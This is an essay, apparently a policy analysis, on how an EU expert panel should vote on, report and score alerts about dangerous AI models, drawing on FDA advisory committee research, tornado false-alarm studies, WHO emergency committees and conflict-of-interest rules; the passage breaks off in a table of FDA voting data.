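The panel votes on each draft alert. Voting makes every expert take a position and gives the AI Office a single answer from 60 people. If the experts only discussed the model, officials could quote whichever member suited them.

Most people who have served on FDA advisory committees want to keep voting. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees* draws on interviews in 2024 with 30 current and former members, 87% of whom rated voting as very important. It also cites a 3D Communications survey of more than 400 members, in which 95% wanted to keep votes on benefits and risks. But members may well overrate their own votes. Robert Califf, the FDA's commissioner at the time, called votes useful but didn't think every meeting needed one.

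The usual complaint is that a tally leaves out how sure the members were and why they disagreed.

### How often members struggle with a yes-or-no vote

*Difficulty With Binary Voting Among FDA Oncology Advisory Committee Members* (Greenberg, Hopen et al., 2025) looked for signs of that problem in transcripts from the FDA's cancer drug committee. Between January 2008 and October 2022, members cast 1,021 votes and explained 990 of them. In 92 of the explanations (9.3%), the member described struggling to decide.

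The most common reason, given in 28 statements, was an unconvincing analysis that the company had devised after the trial. Another 23 members were torn because patients badly needed a new treatment. Others mentioned weak study design, too little data or serious side effects, and seven objected to the wording of the question. One member described the decision as "51-49 in my head", and another would have preferred a scale from 1 to 10.

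Difficulty depended a lot on what the FDA asked. These are the study's estimates for four kinds of question:

| Question | Chance that a member found the vote difficult |
|---|---|
| Should the FDA approve the drug? | 4% |
| Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | 9% |
| Does the drug need a randomised trial first? | 15% |
| Should an approved use stay or be withdrawn? | 19% |

An alert about a released model is most like the last question, so the overall figure may understate how often EU members would struggle. But the estimate for that question comes from only 65 votes, and the 95% confidence interval for its difference from the first question runs from 4 to 25 percentage points.

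Greenberg and colleagues conclude that difficulty alone is no reason to abandon yes-or-no votes. That seems right, but an easy vote can still hide how sure each member is. A member who is 70% sure and one who is 99% sure may both vote yes without hesitation. The study was also able to count only the doubts that members admitted in public, just after taking a position they had to defend.

A tally can hide members' doubts. *Voting behavior during FDA Medical Device Advisory Committee panel meetings* (Maisel-Campbell, Schlessinger and colleagues, 2022) examined 521 votes at 49 meetings from 2011 to 2016. It classed members as uncertain if they were confident that a device was safe but not that it worked, or the reverse. Of the 361 votes for approval, 43 came from uncertain members, and the tally counted those votes the same as the rest.

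The odds of abstaining or voting against the majority were about seven times as high for uncertain members as for the others. The majority supported the device at 43 of the 49 meetings, so this mostly means that uncertain members tended not to vote for approval, as one would expect. Members who spoke more also dissented more, perhaps because people who disagree have more to explain. A chair who cuts off the longest speakers to save time may therefore limit what the panel hears from dissenters.

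### Following earlier votes

Some members vote with earlier speakers against their own judgement, which economists call herding. FDA procedure made this easy until the summer of 2007, because committee members voted aloud one after another and each could explain their vote before the next person spoke. The FDA was concerned that early votes would create "momentum", so it introduced the current system, in which everyone votes at once and explains afterwards. Members voted by raising their hands until 2009, when machines were introduced. The agency rejected secret ballots because it wanted each opinion to be identified with the expert who held it.

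*Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (Newham and Midjord, 2019) used this change to estimate how much earlier votes had swayed later ones. About half of the members were willing to herd, meaning they would vote against their own assessment if previous votes went the other way. Only about 9% of the votes cast in sequence were herd votes, presumably because earlier votes often agreed with what the member already thought. Temporary members were more prone to herding than standing members.

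Urfalino and Costa (2010), in *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees*, attribute more of the agreement to experts thinking alike. They collected 38 votes from the last two and a half years of the old system, 17 of them unanimous. They argue that pressure to conform can't explain most of these, because large majorities were common and sharp splits were rare. But conformity would also produce large majorities, so this isn't strong evidence.

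When panel members voted aloud and explained their votes at the same time, they could give "yes" a slightly different meaning, and later voters might then be answering a different question. Separating the vote from the explanation prevents this.

*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, by Chan and Markou, is the largest study of the change. It covers 1,091 questions voted on at 563 meetings from 1999 to 2016. The share of unanimous votes fell from about 45% under the old system to 26% under the new one, and Chan and Markou attribute most of the fall to better discussion. Members who can't hear their colleagues' votes before casting their own have more reason to question them beforehand. After the change, members directed more of their questions to each other and shared the speaking time more equally.

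Chan and Markou also used language software to measure how widely each discussion ranged. Wider discussions ended in unanimous votes less often. Once the analysis controlled for the breadth of discussion, the direct effect of the voting rule shrank by more than half and was no longer statistically significant.

Herding could still be a partial cause. A standard FDA drug committee has eleven members, so a 9% rate means about one herd vote per question, and one vote can decide whether the result is unanimous.

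Decisions may have improved too. Under simultaneous voting, the drugs that committees recommended were less likely to be withdrawn later or to need a boxed warning, the FDA's most prominent safety warning. Emory University's *Why Simultaneous Voting Makes for Good Decisions* reports that wrong decisions were half as likely. That figure is only suggestive, because every committee switched at the same time, leaving none under the old rule for comparison, and the FDA tightened its rules on financial conflicts at around that time.

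Still, simultaneous voting has almost no downside, and the EU panel should adopt it. The panel could easily end up voting in sequence by accident, for instance if supporters of a draft alert added their names one by one to a shared document. Collecting the 20 authorisations for a document request could also reveal, long before the vote, which members are worried. An online ballot that hides results until it closes would prevent members from copying votes, though it wouldn't stop them guessing how colleagues they respect will vote.

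### A majority of members

Article 18 of the European Commission's founding rules requires "at least a simple majority of the members" for an alert. According to the preamble, this is because an alert could have serious implications for the developer.

An earlier draft set a higher threshold, a qualified majority. In November 2024, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, argued in comments on the draft that this was unnecessary because an alert doesn't automatically place a model in the more strictly regulated class. It said the higher threshold could deadlock the panel or keep important evidence from the AI Office, and it wanted a fast procedure because AI was developing quickly.

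The case for a higher bar is that an alert can trigger an investigation and extra legal duties for the developer. After a vote of 31 to 29, the developer would point out that nearly half the experts disagreed. An alert with 45 votes would be much harder to dismiss.

Some simple arithmetic helps to compare the rules. Suppose that a model is dangerous, and that each of the 60 members independently recognises this with probability 0.6. The chance that at least 31 vote yes is the sum, for every *k* from 31 to 60, of

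C(60, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(60 − k)

where C(60, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* members out of 60. The total is about 93%, so a panel of fairly unreliable judges can be quite reliable as a group. For a safe model, suppose that each member wrongly sees danger with probability 0.4. The same method then gives the chance of a false alarm:

| Members voting | Yes votes needed | Alert if the model is dangerous | Alert if it is safe |
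|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 31 (Article 18) | 93% | 4% |
| 50 | 31 (Article 18) | 45% | 0.1% |
| 40 | 31 (Article 18) | 2% | Almost 0% |
| 40 | 21 (majority of votes cast) | 87% | 7% |
| 60 | 40 (two-thirds of members) | 18% | Almost 0% |

A two-thirds rule would nearly eliminate false alarms, but at this level of skill the panel would miss most dangerous models. If each member were right 75% of the time, a two-thirds vote would succeed in roughly 95% of cases, so a higher threshold makes more sense when the evidence is clear. Alerts will often concern unclear evidence, since the law requires only "reason to suspect", so the Future of Life Institute was right to favor a simple majority.

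However, the institute's win is smaller than it looks. The simple majority is counted against all members, including those absent, so absences bring it close to a qualified majority of those voting. If 45 members vote, an alert needs 31 of them, or 69%. If 40 vote, an alert that had a 93% chance of passing at full attendance has almost no chance.

Abstentions also count against an alert under Article 18. Seven per cent of the votes in the device study were abstentions, and a specialist in manipulation might reasonably abstain on an alert about pathogens. The ballot should therefore ask whether the evidence, including the judgement of the relevant specialists, gives reason to suspect the stated danger. A non-specialist can answer that question without claiming expertise in biology.

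Each ballot should also cover only one danger. If 20 members suspect a model of helping hackers and a different 20 suspect it of helping to make pathogens, an alert that the model poses one danger or the other could get 40 votes, even though neither claim has majority support.

The founding rules require the panel to write its own voting procedures, "including through silence procedure", in which a circulated text is approved unless members object by a deadline. The panel has apparently not published its rules of procedure yet, so it is unclear whether silence could count as consent to an alert.

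A panel shouldn't count silence as a yes vote on an alert, though it can when approving minutes. If 20 members ignored the email and the panel counted them as yes votes, only 11 of the other 40 would need to agree. On the assumptions above, an alert about a safe model would then pass 96% of the time. Diplomats often use a stricter version of this rule, in which a single objection blocks the text, but that would give each of the 60 members a veto.

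A better way to deal with absences is to keep the ballot open for several days and follow up with members who haven't voted. The founding rules already require members to respond to the chair and the secretariat. The Commission could also change the rule to a majority of votes cast, with a minimum turnout of 40.

The rules require a way to withdraw an alert but don't specify who may do it. The panel should require the same majority to withdraw an alert as to send one, so that a chair under pressure can't withdraw it alone.

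### When members share the same information

All these percentages hold only if members judge independently, and they won't, because they read the same research and talk to each other. When an alert rests on confidential documents, most of them will also depend on the same summary by the rapporteur.

Suppose that when a model is dangerous, the summary conveys the danger well three times out of four, and each member then votes yes with probability 0.7. In the remaining cases the summary is misleading and the probability is 0.3. Each member still votes yes 60% of the time on average (0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3), but the panel now sends the alert only about 75% of the time instead of 93%, because it nearly always sends it when the summary is good and almost never when the summary is misleading. Enlarging the panel to 6,000 members would not improve this. If every member adopted the view of one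 rapporteur who was right 60% of the time, the panel would also be right 60% of the time, even though every vote would be 60 to 0.

Experts with the same training can also err together. *A Method for Analysis of Expert Committee Decision-Making* examines 37 meetings of the FDA panel on circulatory devices and finds that members from similar medical specialties tended to use similar language, and that members who used similar language tended to vote alike. Their training may shape how they read the data. If so, ten computer security researchers who agree about a model may provide far fewer than ten independent opinions.

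Adding members won't fix a misleading summary, which is another reason for the two contributors to write their own. The panel could also ask members for their private judgements before and after the discussion. If 25 members suspected danger beforehand and 50 did afterwards, the AI Office should ask what changed their minds, since it could have been a good argument or one very confident colleague.

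### How to report a divided vote

Imagine two alerts that each pass by 40 votes to 20. In the first, the 40 supporters put the chance that the model is dangerous at 35%, and the 20 opponents put it at 10%. In the second, the figures are 90% and 25%. The average estimate is about 27% for the first model and 68% for the second, but an official who saw only the tally couldn't tell the two alerts apart.

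A bare tally protects individual panel members because nobody outside the panel knows who voted which way. This makes it easier to be candid, but also to vote carelessly. Readers also can't tell from the tally whether the members who understood the subject were in the majority.

Named votes with reasons, as at the FDA, solve that problem. Whether they also make members less frank depends on the kind of pressure members face. Urfalino and Costa borrow the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's distinction between voters whom somebody else could punish or reward for their vote and voters who stand to gain from the result itself, such as a doctor with shares in the drug company. A secret ballot protects the first kind of voter but does nothing about the second. The FDA and its critics mostly worry about the second kind, so they favour open votes.

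The EU panel is different because its members can't work for a developer. But they may still hope for research access to a developer's models or a job there later, and they need the Commission to renew their terms. A secret ballot does help against these pressures. The panel could publish each voter's reasons and speciality with the alert, then add the names once the AI Office has closed the case. Readers will guess who the voters are when only two or three members know a subject, but most members would have some protection.

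Minority opinions are already normal in European science advice. EU law requires the European Food Safety Authority to record them, and when the European Medicines Agency's committees can't reach consensus, they must set out the divergent positions and the reasons for them. The founding rules for the AI panel don't mention dissent.

A developer will quote any dissent in its own defence, but its staff would probably have found the objection anyway, and an alert that answers the objection is more convincing than one that leaves it out. The AI Office can also use dissent to decide what to test first. Written minority opinions encourage candour too, because a member who doubts one part of an alert can vote for the alert and put those doubts on record. The panel should set a short deadline for these opinions, because dissenters could otherwise delay an alert by writing slowly.

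A range of probabilities is the best way to convey uncertainty. Each member would privately estimate the probability that the model could cause the stated harm, and the alert would give the median and the range covering the middle half of the estimates. For the two alerts above, those ranges would be 10% to 35% and 25% to 90%. Greenberg and colleagues caution that numerical votes may be harder to interpret, and few members will have had much practice at giving probabilities. Officials might also start ignoring anything below 50%, even though the legal threshold is lower. But a member who thinks the chance is 40% can say so instead of rounding it to yes or no.

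The panel should keep the yes-or-no vote because Article 18 needs one, and attach the range and any minority opinion to the alert. It should also report votes that fail. If 28 of 60 experts suspected that a model was dangerous, the AI Office would receive no alert, but it should still know about those 28 votes. The panel could send the tally and the reasons as ordinary advice, if its rules of procedure allow it.

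The public may see none of this, since the secretariat doesn't have to publish alerts. The Future of Life Institute asked the Commission to publish them without identifying the model or its developer. With so few leading developers, readers could often guess which one was involved, but other scientists could at least check the panel's reasoning and see how divided it was.

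## False alarms and missed dangers

Even a panel that votes carefully will sometimes send an alert about a safe model or fail to send one about a dangerous model. Reducing one kind of mistake usually makes the other more common, so the panel has to decide how many false alarms it will accept to avoid missing one dangerous model.

### The four outcomes of a warning system

| | The model is dangerous | The model is safe |
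|---|---|---|
| The panel sends an alert | Hit | False alarm |
| The panel sends no alert | Miss | All clear |

*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) describes how the US National Weather Service scores its tornado warnings with the same four categories. Its detection rate is the share of tornadoes it warned about. Its false alarm ratio is the share of warnings that were not followed by a tornado, which was 74% over the five years before the study.

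A panel that lowers its threshold for issuing a warning catches more dangerous models but also raises more false alarms, because some safe models do alarming things in tests and some dangerous ones behave well. Only better evidence, such as a developer's logs, can reduce both mistakes at once.

The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that tornado forecasters' skill hadn't changed in recent years, but that they had adopted a higher threshold for issuing a warning. They raised fewer false alarms, missed more tornadoes and gave people less time to take shelter.

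### How likely the danger must be

Suppose the panel puts the probability that a model is dangerous at *p*. Let *c* be the cost of a false alarm, including the AI Office's time and the developer's lost sales. Let *L* be the loss that an alert would avert if the model is dangerous. Sending the alert has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *c*, and staying silent has an expected cost of *p* × *L*. The panel should send the alert when silence would cost more:

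p × L > (1 − p) × c, which rearranges to p > c / (c + L)

If *c* is 1 and *L* is 50, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. All the numbers in this calculation are illustrative, because nobody has measured how much harm a false alarm about an AI model does.

False alarms may also make officials take later alerts less seriously. If that lost credibility, *k*, adds 4 units of harm, each false alarm does 5 units of harm instead of 1, and the threshold rises to 5/55, or about 9%.

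In the formula, *L* is only the loss that an alert would prevent, which may be much smaller than the total harm. If the AI Office acted on only half of the panel's alerts, *L* would fall to 25 and the 9% threshold would rise to 17%. An alert that arrives after criminals have copied the model may prevent almost none of the harm.

Members could also disagree widely about *L*, the loss from a catastrophe. If some put it at 50,000 units, their threshold would be 0.01%, and almost any powerful model would cross it. The formula is therefore better for checking whether the panel's usual threshold is sensible than for deciding a particular case.

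Even the 9% threshold is well below the roughly 30% that American judges associated with "reasonable suspicion". If Article 90 requires a similar probability, the panel may be unable to send a formal alert about an unlikely catastrophe even when the expected loss would justify one. It would need a milder kind of warning for those cases.

### Why most alerts could be wrong

Suppose a panel reviews 200 models, two of which are dangerous. It catches 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. On average, it will send 1.8 correct alerts and 9.9 false alarms, so only about 15% of its alerts will be right. The panel is good at telling dangerous models from safe ones, but most of its alerts are false because there are 99 safe models for every dangerous one.

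A panel that raised ten false alarms in twelve alerts would still have cut the number of models needing a closer look from 200 to about 12, while missing only one dangerous model in ten. A flagged model would be 15 times as likely to be dangerous as one picked at random. Yet officials might conclude from the false alarms that the panel was incompetent.

A second check would help a lot. If the AI Office examined the flagged models with a test that was as accurate as the panel's and whose errors were independent of the panel's, about 77% of the models that failed both checks would be dangerous. The real figure would probably be lower, because the office and the panel would often rely on the same information from the developer.

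Many false alarms can be worth accepting if the disaster is bad enough. In *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2026) applied a forecasting model to past data from several volcanoes. At Mount Ontake in Japan, where an eruption killed 63 people in 2014, the forecasts would have raised 40 false alarms but cut losses by about 90%. At Mount Ruapehu in New Zealand, which had only two minor eruptions during the study period, using the forecasts would have cost more overall than doing nothing. A useful AI panel could likewise look like a waste of money for years.

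These estimates assume that people would have obeyed every warning, however many earlier ones had proved false. To see how much that assumption matters, compare the panel above with a stricter one that catches 60% of dangerous models and flags only 1% of safe ones. Each miss costs 50 units:

| Illustrative results for 200 models | Lenient panel | Strict panel |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models caught, out of 2 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
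| Safe models flagged, out of 198 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 15% | 38% |
| Total cost if a false alarm costs 1 | 20 | 42 |
| Total cost if a false alarm costs 5 | 60 | 50 |

If false alarms don't reduce credibility, the lenient panel results in less than half as much damage as the strict one. If each false alarm also lowers credibility by 4 units, the strict panel does slightly better. The right threshold for issuing an alert therefore depends heavily on whether false alarms make people stop listening.

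### Evidence on crying wolf

Much of the research on this question concerns tornadoes. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, used a regression to compare American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false alarm ratios, holding other factors constant. A ratio one standard deviation higher was associated with 12–29% more deaths and 14–32% more injuries.

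But we can't tell from casualty figures whether the victims had ignored a warning, and places with many false alarms may differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier. Simmons and Sutter also found that longer notice reduced casualties about as much as fewer false alarms did. They concluded that the weather service couldn't save lives just by raising or lowering its threshold for warnings.

Trainor and colleagues interviewed 804 people by telephone within weeks of 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings between 2008 and 2010, and asked what they had done in response. For each additional ten percentage points in a county's false alarm ratio, the odds that a resident had taken any protective action were about 18% lower.

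Strangely, residents' own impressions of how often false alarms happened made no significant difference. Nearly two-thirds thought false alarms were rare, although most of the areas had false alarm ratios above 50%. People may learn from false alarms without keeping count, or something else about those counties may explain the result. The response rate was only 11%, so the sample may also have been unusual.

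A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found no such effect in four online surveys of 4,162 adults in the southeastern United States. The actual false alarm ratio in a person's county didn't predict whether they reported taking protective action, and people who believed that false alarms were common were slightly more likely to report it. By contrast, *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) found that people who thought tornado warnings were inaccurate trusted the weather service less, and that this lowered their stated willingness to respond, though the survey used a hypothetical warning.

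Experiments avoid the problem of comparing different places. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had 388 students play a game. Each simulated night, the students decided whether to spend $1,000 of play money on salting a town's roads or risk a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell below freezing. A computer advised them, and the researchers varied how readily it recommended salting.

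Groups with very high or very low false alarm rates made worse decisions. Raising the threshold at which the computer recommended salt from a 20% to a 30% chance of freezing didn't significantly change compliance or the quality of decisions. That isn't surprising, because it cut the share of false alarms only from 64% to 60%. Telling students the probability of freezing improved compliance and decisions.

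Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, tested a much bigger difference in false alarm rates on 2,000 people in the United Kingdom. Participants played ten rounds in which extreme weather could wipe out their 500 points, and stated how many points they would give up for protection. Over the first nine rounds, one group received false alarms 48% of the time and another 13%. When a warning came in the tenth round, the first group offered 305 points on average and the second 330. The effect was small, at 0.2 standard deviations, but it lasted, with false alarms in the first three rounds affecting offers about as much as those in the last three.

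The probability stated in the forecast had a much larger effect than the history of false alarms, and people who had received many false alarms still offered more when the stated probability was higher. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* reports a similar result from an experiment in which forecasts with probabilities were better than flat recommendations at getting people to act on a warning. Forecasts that gave both a probability and a recommendation kept most of the benefit. Both results support attaching the panel members' probabilities to every alert.

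The British experiment also allows a rough check on the credibility cost of 4 units. The first group had about three more false alarms than the second and offered 7.6% less, or about 2.4% less per false alarm. If an alert's effect shrank in the same proportion, each false alarm would lead to a loss of 2.4% of the 50 units at stake in the next real danger, or 1.2 units. The threshold would then be about 4%. A credibility cost of 4 would be about right if one false alarm weakened the response to the next three real dangers. A game about the weather is limited evidence for AI alerts, but it suggests that the credibility cost is neither zero nor enormous.

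Officials at the AI Office may react differently from people deciding whether to shelter. They can read the panel's reasons and investigate before they act, so they may forgive a well-argued mistake. But checking a false alarm could take a small team weeks, while a resident who shelters loses only a few minutes. Ardid and colleagues note that people still evacuate for tsunami warnings despite many false alarms, and suggest that good communication and trust in the institution matter more than the number of alarms.

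Requiring 31 votes may protect the panel's credibility, because an alert that any single member could send would be easier to ignore. *The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation* (2019) uses game theory to model an authority that orders evacuations and a person who decides whether to obey. Making an order more burdensome to issue can restore obedience, because the person knows that the authority wouldn't give one lightly.

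### The World Health Organization's emergency committees

The World Health Organization (WHO) has had to publicly weigh false alarms against missed dangers. When an outbreak looks serious, its director-general can convene an emergency committee of outside experts. The committee advises on whether to declare a "public health emergency of international concern", and the director-general decides. The committee faces a similar choice to a warning panel about when to raise the alarm, though it isn't a warning panel, because it can't convene itself.

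In April 2009, WHO declared an emergency over a new strain of H1N1 influenza, and in June it announced a pandemic. The virus spread around the world, but most people who caught it had a mild illness. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths. Researchers later estimated that the virus had killed between 150,000 and 575,000 people, which is within the range of ordinary flu seasons, although the victims were younger. Governments had bought large amounts of vaccine that they never used.

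Critics at the Council of Europe accused WHO of exaggerating the threat. In 2010 the medical journal BMJ and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that experts who had helped write WHO's earlier pandemic guidance had received money from drug companies, and that WHO had not disclosed this. WHO had also kept the names of its emergency committee's members secret, to protect them from outside pressure. An independent review in 2011 found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced the pandemic declaration, but it criticised the secrecy and the lack of a clear measure of severity.

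The outbreak met WHO's definition of a pandemic, which depended on how far the virus had spread, not how many people it killed. The public reasonably expected something deadlier. An alert about an AI model could cause the same confusion if it gave the probability of harm but not its severity. Secrecy also made WHO harder to defend, because outsiders couldn't check who had advised it. But the episode isn't good evidence that false alarms weaken later responses, because nobody can tell how governments would have responded to the next outbreak without the earlier alarm.

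WHO made the opposite mistake with Ebola in West Africa. Guinea reported an outbreak in March 2014, and in June the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières said it was out of control. WHO did not convene an emergency committee until 6 August. The members agreed unanimously that there was an emergency, and the director-general declared one on 8 August, when more than 900 people had already died. The epidemic eventually killed over 11,000.

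The criticism over influenza may have made WHO more cautious, but officials also worried about offending the affected countries and damaging their economies. The committee's threshold can't explain the delay, because its members supported a declaration at their first meeting. The delay is a reason to let a panel start its own work, as the EU's rules do.

WHO's expert committee on the new coronavirus hesitated when it met on 22 and 23 January 2020. China then had 557 confirmed cases. According to WHO's *Statement on the meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2020), the members had "divergent views", but agreed that the situation was urgent and that they should meet again within days. Down To Earth's *'Neither severity, source nor extent of virus' transmission completely known yet'* (2020) quotes the chair, Didier Houssin, as saying that half of them wanted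 to declare an emergency.

WHO waited until the committee's second meeting, on 30 January, to declare an emergency (Ravelo, 2020, *WHO declares coronavirus outbreak a global public health emergency*). By then, China had more than 7,700 confirmed cases, although part of the increase came from wider testing.

At the first meeting, some members thought it was too early for a declaration because the only choices were yes and no. The committee asked WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert. A review of the Ebola response had made a similar suggestion in 2015. With such a level, a divided committee could have issued a formal warning a week earlier. It is much less certain that governments would have used that week, since many did little even after the full declaration.

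When WHO's member states amended the rules in 2024, they added a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency". The director-general can declare one for an outbreak of infectious disease that is spreading widely, or is likely to, and threatens to overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies. The amendments took effect for most countries in September 2025. The new level will help WHO distinguish a catastrophe from a lesser emergency. Negotiators also discussed an earlier, milder alert but left it out, so a committee that is split over whether to declare any emergency still has to choose between yes and no.

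### Success, bad luck and bad judgement

If a model is dangerous when the panel sends an alert, the alert is correct, even if the developer then repairs the model's safeguards and nobody is harmed. Such an alert is probably very valuable, but to outsiders it looks exactly like a false alarm because no disaster followed.

AI evaluators can sometimes test what would have happened without a warning, whereas volcanologists can't rerun an eruption. The test requires a copy of the model and its safeguards as they were on the day of the alert, so the AI Office should ask the developer to keep one at the start of every inquiry. The office could then test that version for the danger the panel described. Without such a test, the panel should list the outcome as unresolved, because both the panel and the office would like to claim that they prevented a disaster.

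If the old version turns out to have been safe, the alert was a false alarm, but it may still have been reasonable. When a panel sends alerts at a 30% chance of danger, most of them should prove wrong. A false alarm shows bad judgement only if the panel misread the evidence it had or overlooked something it should have known, such as that the safeguards were switched off during a test. Because hindsight makes almost any error look avoidable, someone who neither supported nor opposed the alert should review the file as it stood on the day the alert was sent.

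Ordinary people draw this distinction too. When Trainor and colleagues asked what a false alarm was, 41% of respondents described a warning that was justified but didn't come true, and 35% described one issued without good reason. Some in the second group thought forecasters had lied. The weather service has no routine way to tell the public that a warning was a false alarm, or why. The panel should explain each false alarm to the AI Office and, where confidentiality allows, to the public. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) advises that transparency from agencies can reduce scepticism about a warning and its source.

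### Milder alerts and expiry dates

A preliminary notice would suit dangers that are too unlikely or too poorly understood for a qualified alert. In it, the panel would ask the AI Office only to obtain certain documents or watch for certain incidents. Because this is less burdensome than a full inquiry, the panel could justify it at a lower probability of danger. If a mistaken notice caused a loss of 0.5 units and a correct one averted a loss of 10, the threshold would be about 5%, compared with 9% for the full alert in the earlier example.

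Article 90 provides for only one kind of alert, but the panel could send a notice as ordinary advice. A notice would carry less legal weight, and members might use it to avoid a hard decision. In January 2020, an intermediate level could have brought the first warning forward by a week, but it could also have given the committee an excuse to postpone the full declaration. The panel should therefore specify in each notice what evidence would lead it to issue an alert and the date by which it will decide. Members could set some of these criteria in advance, as researchers do with stopping boundaries in clinical trials.

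More than two alert levels would probably be too many. From 2002 the US government rated the threat of terrorism on a scale of five colours. The national rating never fell below yellow, the middle colour, so most people stopped paying attention to it. In 2011 the government replaced the scale with alerts about particular threats, each with an end date.

A review date is safer than an automatic end date, which would stop old warnings from piling up but let a developer outlast an alert by stalling. Six months after sending an alert, for example, the panel would have to confirm, amend or withdraw it. If the members failed to decide, the alert would stand and the AI Office would know that the review was overdue.

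The panel also shouldn't drop an alert after one reassuring test. In Ardid and colleagues' method for volcanoes, a warning starts when the estimated risk crosses a threshold and ends only after the risk has stayed below it for several days. With a five-day wait, warnings at New Zealand's Whakaari would have been active on 118 of 1,645 days. For an AI model, the panel might keep the alert in place until two different evaluators have tested the version that customers use and neither has found a problem.

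The process for withdrawing an alert should be hard to abuse, and the panel should give its reason for each withdrawal, because a fix by the developer and a mistake by the panel have very different implications for the next alert. A notice without a reason would needlessly damage the panel's reputation in the first case and hide its error in the second.

### Keeping score

A public scorecard would let outsiders judge the panel by more than its most famous mistake. It could give the number of correct alerts, false alarms and unresolved alerts each year without naming the models. But the numbers would be small, so a bad year could easily be due to chance. If two of twelve alerts proved right, the 95% confidence interval for the panel's true success rate would run from about 5% to 45%.

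Misses are harder to count, because nobody investigates a model that the panel didn't flag. Random checks would seldom find one. In the illustrative example, an average of only 0.2 of the about 188 unflagged models are dangerous, so the AI Office could test dozens without finding a dangerous one. Most misses will become known only through incidents. After each serious incident, the panel should publish whether it had considered the model and, if so, why it didn't flag it.

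A scorecard that counted only hits and false alarms would also tempt members to send alerts only when they were nearly certain. Weather forecasters have long used a fairer measure, the Brier score, which penalises each forecast by the square of its error:

penalty = (stated probability − outcome)²

An alert's penalty is the squared difference between its stated probability of danger and the outcome, which is 1 if the model was dangerous and 0 if it was safe. If the model proved safe, an alert that put the danger at 30% would receive a penalty of 0.09, while one that put it at 90% would receive 0.81. Forecasters minimize their expected penalty by stating the probability they believe, so they gain nothing by exaggerating or hedging. The panel should score its failed votes in the same way once it is known whether the model was dangerous, because otherwise members could protect their record by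 staying silent about doubtful cases.

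## Conflicts of interest among panel members

A scorecard will take years to fill. Until then, a developer that wants to discredit an alert will probably start by asking who pays the panel members who voted for it.

A conflict of interest is a tie, usually financial, that could bias a member's judgement or reasonably appear to. The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) uses nearly the same definition. By that standard, researchers who own shares in a developer have a conflict even if they vote for an alert that lowers the share price. Guidance attached to the call adds that a declared interest isn't necessarily a conflict, because officials must still decide whether it is relevant to the panel's work. A tie is therefore a reason to check for a conflict, and a conflict is a risk of bias rather than proof of it.

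### Pay, shares and looser ties

Direct pay from a developer is the most obvious conflict of interest, because the developer can stop paying. It can't take away a member's shares, but they may lose value if the AI Office opens an inquiry into the company. The inquiry may also raise the value of a rival's shares, so a member with a stake in Anthropic also has a conflict in a case about OpenAI.

Research funding usually goes to a laboratory and pays for students and equipment. In AI, it may also come as computing power or early access to a model. A researcher whose next paper depends on that access has a reason to avoid offending the developer. If the developer has a contract with a panel member's employer, its money helps pay the member's salary, even though the member may never handle it.

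The hope of a future job is harder to detect because it leaves no record. Applicants use the Commission's form to declare jobs, consultancies, unpaid posts, advisory board roles and research support from the past five years, including support for their institution. They also declare patents, the interests of close family, and current holdings above €10,000, or 5% of the votes, in any one company. Members must also report upcoming activities, which would include a job they had accepted but probably not one they were hoping for.

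### Whether a firm opinion is a conflict

The form also asks whether applicants have held a position in which they "defended an opinion" in the field. In December 2011, the FDA barred one of its advisers from a vote on Yaz and similar birth control pills, which raise the risk of blood clots, because of an opinion he had made public. The adviser, Sidney Wolfe of the consumer group Public Citizen, had already advised women against the pills.

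The committee voted 15 to 11 that the pills' benefits outweighed their risks. Journalists later reported that four members of the majority had ties to companies that made or licensed the pills. Without those four votes, the result would have been a tie. *Red Tape Tightrope* (2014), a law review article on the FDA's rules, discusses the case as part of the argument for tightening them.

The FDA seems to have had its priorities backwards. Wolfe had looked at evidence and reached a conclusion, as experts are supposed to do. Still, people can find it hard to abandon a conclusion they have defended in public. The National Academies' *Ensuring Committee Integrity*, a chapter on FDA committees, calls this problem "intellectual bias" and treats it separately from financial conflicts. *The Infectious Diseases Society of America Lyme guidelines* points out that citing one's own research in a guideline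 can help a career and bring in grants, so experts can also have a financial interest in their opinions.

An opinion alone shouldn't count as a conflict of interest, because excluding everyone with a firm view on whether AI is dangerous would cost the panel many of the people who have studied the question. But a member who has publicly called a particular model dangerous or safe shouldn't be the rapporteur for an alert about it. That member can still vote, since colleagues know their view.

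### Ties and votes at the FDA

*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) examined 221 meetings of the FDA's drug committees from 2001 to 2004. At least one member or voting consultant declared a conflict at 73% of them. For 76 meetings about particular products, the researchers could compare the declarations with a yes-or-no vote.

They did this in several ways. First, they checked whether committees with more conflicted members were more favourable to the drug, and found no relationship. Then they compared individuals within the same meeting, leaving out unanimous votes:

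| Member's tie | Likelihood of voting for the drug, relative to members without that tie | 95% confidence interval | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the drug's maker | 0.74 | 0.39 to 1.39 | 11 |
| To a competitor | 1.20 | 1.12 to 1.28 | 18 |
| To either | 1.10 | 1.03 to 1.17 | 23 |

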